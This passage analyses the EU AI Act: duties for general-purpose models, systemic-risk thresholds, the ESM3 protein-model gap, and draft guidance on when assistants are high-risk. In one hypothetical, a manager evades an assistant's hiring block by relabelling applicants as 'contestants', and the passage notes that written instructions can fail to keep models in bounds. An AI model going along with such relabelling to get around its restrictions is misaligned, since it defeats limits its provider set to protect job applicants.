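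The Council of the EU (2022) formally adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, but it had settled the text before the release. By January, ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users. The Parliament had not yet settled its own position, so it was able to add requirements for the models themselves, including risk reduction, checks on data sources and testing with independent experts.

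Several governments, including those of France, Germany, Italy and Spain, resisted the Parliament's approach. Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023 after a 36-hour session. The final text dropped the term "foundation model", and Gstrein and colleagues consider its requirements somewhat looser than the Parliament's.

### Rules based on what a model can do

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be integrated into many downstream products. Models used only for research, development or prototyping before release are exempt. For the rest, the definition applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". Under the intended-purpose test, a company's description of its product can determine how the product is regulated, but a developer cannot avoid this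 definition by calling its model a writing assistant or forbidding customers to use it for hiring.

Article 53 requires the provider of any such model to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. The second duty partly addresses the complaint about downstream firms, and Article 25 adds duties to cooperate. None of the four duties in Article 53 requires the provider to test whether the model is dangerous.

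That requirement applies to models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. Under Article 51, a model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and the provider must then notify the European Commission. The Commission may change this threshold and can also designate models below the threshold, using criteria such as tested capabilities, number of users and access to tools.

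Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. These duties apply whatever uses the provider intends for the model.

Like intended purpose, counting operations gives a regulator a test that can be applied before a product has any users. But the count is only a proxy for capabilities, so a developer that finds a more efficient way to train can reach the same capabilities below the threshold. Gstrein and colleagues find the criteria for systemic risk vague and complex. They suspect that lawmakers mainly wanted to give the authorities grounds to investigate the largest developers.

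The Act divides duties between the recruitment firm and the model's developer. Because the firm states the hiring purpose, it carries the high-risk duties and has to test for unfair rankings. The developer has to supply documentation and, if the model is above the threshold, look for dangers that could spread to every product built on it. The Act thus kept the industry's principle for finished systems while adding the duties for models that critics wanted.

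The duties for models have applied since August 2025, and on 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to fine providers who break them. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maker of the ranking tool has until December 2027 to comply with the high-risk rules, because the July 2026 amendment postponed them.

### A dangerous model that may not be general

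Basing the rules for models on generality instead of purpose creates a new gap, for models that are powerful in only one field. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines ESM3, a family of models for designing proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. The paper argues that ESM3 could make some steps in developing biological weapons easier, though other researchers dispute this for tools of this kind. It also argues that ESM3's provider should have to assess and reduce the risk, and concludes that the Act does not currently require this.

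Under the Act, only a general-purpose model can have systemic risk, so Article 55 doesn't apply to a model that fails the definition in Article 3(63), however dangerous it is. The Act does not define "significant generality", and its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, give conflicting guidance. Recital 98 suggests that a model is general if it has at least a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) and was trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision. The smallest ESM3 model has 1.4 billion parameters, but the examples in recital 99 are models that handle text, audio, images or video.

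The Commission took the narrower view in its non-binding guidelines. As an indication, it treats a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10^23 operations and the model can generate language, or can make images or video from text. It reasons that language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason across an unusually wide range of tasks. It excludes models for chess, weather or physical systems. Although users can prompt ESM3 with keywords for a protein's function, it produces protein sequences and the positions of atoms, not text. The keyword prompts are hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the model takes no human-language input.

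Qureshi and colleagues treat the language condition as the only obstacle in the guidelines because they put the training of the smallest ESM3 at 1.07×10^24 operations. That figure probably belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. A common estimate multiplies six by the number of parameters and by the number of training tokens, the small units of data that a model reads. For the smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens, this gives about 6.5×10^21 operations, well below the Commission's threshold. If that is right, dropping the language condition would extend the guidelines to the largest version, which users can reach only through an interface with safety filters, but not to the smallest, which anyone can download.

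Qureshi and colleagues' quickest remedy is for the Commission to read "generality" broadly and designate ESM3 under Article 51. Annex XIII gives this reading some support, because its criteria for designation mention biological sequences as a type of input and output. But the reading would depart from the Commission's own guidelines, and only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. They also suggest amending the Act so that the Commission can designate a model for its risks without first finding it general. This would address the problem directly but take much longer.

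BSA has made a similar proposal. It called the Commission's use of training computation arbitrary and asked for a test based on whether a model's core capabilities pose the significant risks that the Act covers. Such a test might include ESM3, which the present one leaves out.

The July 2026 amendment takes another approach in its new ban on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies to a provider if producing such material is the system's intended purpose. It also applies if the system's design or capabilities make that result reasonably foreseeable and reproducible, and the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent it. Such a rule can cover a specialised product even if its provider disclaims the harmful use. A similar rule for protein design would be harder to write, because lawmakers would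 have to specify which outputs are forbidden, and some of the same abilities help researchers develop vaccines.

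## Whether a general-purpose assistant is itself a high-risk system

The Act's rules for models apply to the model inside a product such as ChatGPT. The assistant itself is an AI system, and the Act classifies systems by intended purpose. Under recital 100, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 100*, a system that contains a general-purpose model is a "general-purpose AI system" if the model enables it to serve a variety of purposes. This classification adds few duties of its own, so a company that sells an assistant for any office task has to work out whether "any task" includes the uses listed in Annex III, such as choosing whom to hire.

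### Two provisions that leave the answer open

According to Recital 85 (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 85*), general-purpose systems can either serve as high-risk systems in their own right or become parts of other high-risk systems. Their providers should cooperate closely with the providers of those high-risk systems. The recital's reference to use "by other providers" suggests that lawmakers expected someone other than the assistant's maker to answer for the high-risk use.

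Article 75(2) supports the opposite reading. It covers general-purpose systems that deployers can use directly for at least one high-risk purpose, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75*. If national authorities have sufficient reason to think that such a system breaks the Act, they must evaluate it together with the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models. Whether the provision applies depends on what the system can do, and a business that puts it to a high-risk use is still a deployer. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* suggests that this provision might strengthen regulators' case against the assistant's maker. However, it only sets out how authorities must work together once they suspect a breach, and does not define which systems are high-risk.

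The July 2026 amendment also made joint evaluation less important. The AI Office now has sole responsibility for supervising most assistants whose maker, or a company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. The exceptions include systems for critical infrastructure and systems that law enforcement authorities provide. Joint evaluation therefore matters mainly for assistants that run on a model from outside the maker's group.

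### Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which came out on 19 May, propose an answer in paragraph 12. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. Collect what the provider has written about the system. Besides the materials listed in Article 3(12), paragraph 12 names contracts, terms of service and usage policies.
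2. Ask whether this material presents the system as broadly applicable across many contexts and functions.
3. If it does, check whether the material consistently limits how customers may apply the system, or excludes high-risk uses.
4. If it does neither, the Commission deems the intended purpose to include high-risk uses, and the system is high-risk. This holds "in particular" where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given the system's capabilities.
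5. Disregard an exclusion in the terms of service if the provider's examples or overall presentation promote the same use. Any limits should be clear, concrete and consistent across all the materials.

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes the result as effectively a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes. Smith (2026), in *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default*, points out that this presumption changes what some people had assumed about general-purpose assistants. A company that has never thought about recruitment would now have to rule it out as a use.

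The consultation on the draft guidelines closed on 23 July 2026. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a compliance vendor's guide, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final text by the end of the year, but no final version had appeared by early December. The guidelines will not be binding even in final form, but Secure Privacy expects national authorities to start from them, so a company that departs from them will need a written justification. Pressure to follow the guidelines will be greatest on companies that make both the model and the assistant, because the AI Office, which ran the consultation, will also supervise those companies.

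### One assistant, described three ways

Suppose a company sells an office assistant by subscription. It drafts emails, summarises reports and, if a manager uploads a folder of CVs, ranks the applicants. The first two versions below use the same software, and the third adds a block.

| How the company presents it | Likely result under paragraph 12 | Likely result under Article 3(12) alone |
|---|---|---|
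| "For any task at work", with no limits | High-risk | Unsettled |
| The terms forbid hiring decisions, but a sales video shows a manager ranking applicants | High-risk | High-risk |
| All materials exclude hiring, and the assistant refuses to rank applicants | Not high-risk on account of hiring | Not high-risk on account of hiring |

The second version is the easiest to classify. The statutory list includes sales material, so the video is evidence that the company intends the assistant for hiring. The term forbidding that use contradicts this evidence but doesn't remove it, and disclaimers on medical products have the same effect.

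Classifying the first version as high-risk would be awkward because the Act's requirements depend on the system's purpose, and the company could not test its assistant for "high-risk use" in general. It would have to set measures and thresholds for ranking job applicants, then others for judging creditworthiness, marking exams and every other listed use that its advertising left open. Few companies would attempt this for a product that mostly drafts emails, so in practice paragraph 12 would make them write exclusions for those uses.

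Those exclusions would have to be broader than the ones in the third version. If the company rules out hiring but still sells the assistant for "everything else", the assistant could still be high-risk because the remaining uses include credit and education. The company would have to exclude every use in Annex III to stay out of the category altogether, or else comply with the rules for the uses it kept.

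The draft probably does not require the refusal in the third version, because paragraph 12 concerns limits in the provider's materials and does not mention technical blocks. A block would still be good evidence that the company means what it has written, and it need not be perfect. If a manager evades the block by calling the applicants "contestants", the company can argue that this is misuse, which the Act places outside the intended purpose.

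Paragraph 12 matters much less for the medical chatbot discussed earlier, because the chatbot's status depends mainly on whether it is a medical device. That question still falls under the Medical Device Regulation, which has its own definition of intended purpose.

### When the customer becomes the provider

According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, a business can become the provider of a high-risk system by rebranding it, substantially modifying it, or changing a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The last route expressly includes general-purpose systems, but applies only to systems that were not already high-risk.

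That condition means the assistant's marketing also determines its customers' duties. Suppose a haulage firm buys the third version, bypasses the block and uses the assistant to shortlist drivers. The firm has given the assistant a new, high-risk purpose, so it becomes the provider and takes on the testing, documentation and other duties. If it had bought the first version, which is high-risk from the start under paragraph 12, the same use would not have changed the assistant's purpose. The firm would have remained a deployer, and the assistant's maker would have carried the provider's duties.

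When a customer takes over as provider, the original company stops being the provider of that system but must still help the new one. The July 2026 amendment specified that this help can include enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing and validation. It also made breaches of this duty punishable by fines.

The duty does not apply, however, if the original company has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. A well-drafted exclusion therefore both keeps the assistant out of the high-risk category and ends the company's obligation to help a customer who ignores the exclusion. The haulage firm would have all the duties of a provider but, under this part of Article 25, no right to the documents it needs to fulfil them. This should deter careful employers from using the assistant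 for hiring, but it does little for a driver who applies to a careless employer.

Another part of Article 25 may soften this. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies an AI system or model for use in it to agree in writing on what information and technical access the supplier will give. The rule exempts some open-source components, but not suppliers that have prohibited high-risk uses. The amendment leaves unclear how the two provisions interact when a supplier has forbidden the use its customer has adopted.

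It is also unclear how much a customer must do to change a system's purpose. The software trade group BSA takes the broadest view. In its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), it argues that any use of a general-purpose system for a high-risk task changes the system's purpose, so whoever chooses that use should be responsible. On that view, a café owner who pastes six CVs into a chatbot and asks for the best two becomes the provider of a high-risk AI system. The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a civil-society group, asked the Commission to specify when a deployer takes on a provider's responsibilities, according to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance*. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

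BSA also objects to how the draft treats components. The Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, which might cover a tool that puts CVs into a standard format. In *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act's Risk-Based Approach* (2026), BSA argues that under the draft such a tool could lose the exemption once another company builds it into a larger hiring system. The tool's developer would then face high-risk duties because of a decision it did not make. This complaint is easier to accept than BSA's complaint about assistants, since the developer has not advertised the tool for every use.

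### Can silence count as intent?

Some providers want to treat the user as setting the purpose. CEE Legal Matters describes the argument that most of the responsibility should pass to customers because they decide what to do with a general-purpose system. Article 3(12) rules out the simple form of this argument, because it defines intended purpose as the use "intended by the provider". BSA's version, which relies on Article 25's rule on changes of purpose, fits the Act better. But a customer can change the purpose to hiring only if it did not already include hiring, which is the point in dispute.

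BSA's main objection is that paragraph 12 turns the intended-purpose test into a "capability test". BSA argues that no provider can technically prevent every foreseeable high-risk use, so almost any general assistant would be high-risk and the separate category of general-purpose systems would disappear. *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* (Borak, 2026) reports that other business groups also warned that the draft could bring general-purpose AI into the high-risk category.

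This overstates what the draft requires. An assistant with consistent exclusions stays out of the high-risk category, however capable it is, and paragraph 12 does not require its maker to make misuse impossible. The two categories can also overlap (recital 85). BSA's criticism of the default is stronger, because until now a company could reasonably assume that an assistant with no stated high-risk use was not high-risk, and the draft reverses that assumption.

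BSA asks the Commission to delete the sentence about "feasible and reasonably foreseeable" uses, but an unlimited assistant would still be high-risk under the sentence before it. The deletion might also remove the only hint that a use has to be realistic before it counts. BSA also suggests exempting systems whose providers make clear that they did not specifically design them for high-risk uses. That condition would be very easy to meet, since a company can truthfully say that it did not design its assistant for hiring and still be willing to sell it to recruiters.

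Abel Dantas, who represents a Portuguese technology cooperative on the Commission's AI Act Advisory Forum, defends paragraph 12 in *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*. He calls the industry's reading a straw man, because the text lets companies avoid high-risk classification by limiting the uses. He points out that developers already train chatbots to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions, so they cannot claim they are unable to constrain their models. In his view, an honest provider can comply for the high-risk uses, treat the whole system as high-risk, or build a version that blocks those uses. If providers think a listed use such as marking students' work is less dangerous than the Act assumes, he would rather they argued for changing the list.

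Dantas is right that the draft offers a way out of high-risk classification, but his comparison with bomb-making makes it look easier than it is. Few customers have a legitimate need for bomb instructions, but ranking applicants is much the same operation as comparing suppliers' bids or summarising a pile of reports. A strict block would therefore catch ordinary work, while a loose one would miss disguised requests. The experiment with GPT-4 and Llama-3 also showed that written instructions can fail badly at keeping a model within its limits. Paragraph 12 requires less than the working barrier Dantas and BSA both assume, so compliance would be easier than BSA fears, but the protection would also be weaker than Dantas hopes.

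Whether paragraph 12 is legally correct depends on the meaning of "specified" in Article 3(12). A company that sells a writing assistant and never mentions recruitment has not specified recruitment on any ordinary reading. The medical-device cases support this reading. In *Diagramm Halbach*, the Court declined to find a medical purpose even though the manufacturer discussed medical errors in its brochure.

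Industry has another argument in the July 2026 amendment. Its ban on systems that produce sexual images without consent covers reasonably foreseeable results separately from the intended purpose. If the intended purpose already included such results, much of this separate coverage would be unnecessary. The draft guidelines also distinguish intended use from reasonably foreseeable misuse, two paragraphs before they rely on foreseeability.

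The Commission's best reply is that "for any task at work" includes hiring without naming it, just as advertising a knife for cutting anything includes bread. If only the uses a provider named counted, a company could also avoid the requirements by replacing an honest description of its hiring tool with a broader slogan. The Court considers a law's aims as well as its wording, as it did in *Brain Products*, and the AI Act's aims include protecting people from unfair decisions about their work.

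On balance, paragraph 12 is defensible when an assistant's maker invites customers to use it for everything, but weak when the maker only leaves high-risk uses unmentioned. The draft does not clearly separate these cases, because "broadly applicable" could describe either. Guidelines cannot add to the definition the legislature enacted, so the final version would be easier to defend in court if it tied the presumption to an actual invitation, such as a slogan or a sales demonstration.

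### No enforcement before December 2027

No authority can yet apply this reading to an assistant, since the high-risk rules are not yet in force. The European Union postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I, because technical standards were late and many national authorities were not ready.

Some assistants may be exempt for longer, because a high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption suits machines that leave the factory in their final form, but companies update assistants constantly, and CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) warns that such changes can trigger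 new compliance requirements. If replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change in design, an assistant on sale in November 2027 could lose its exemption when its provider next replaces the model.
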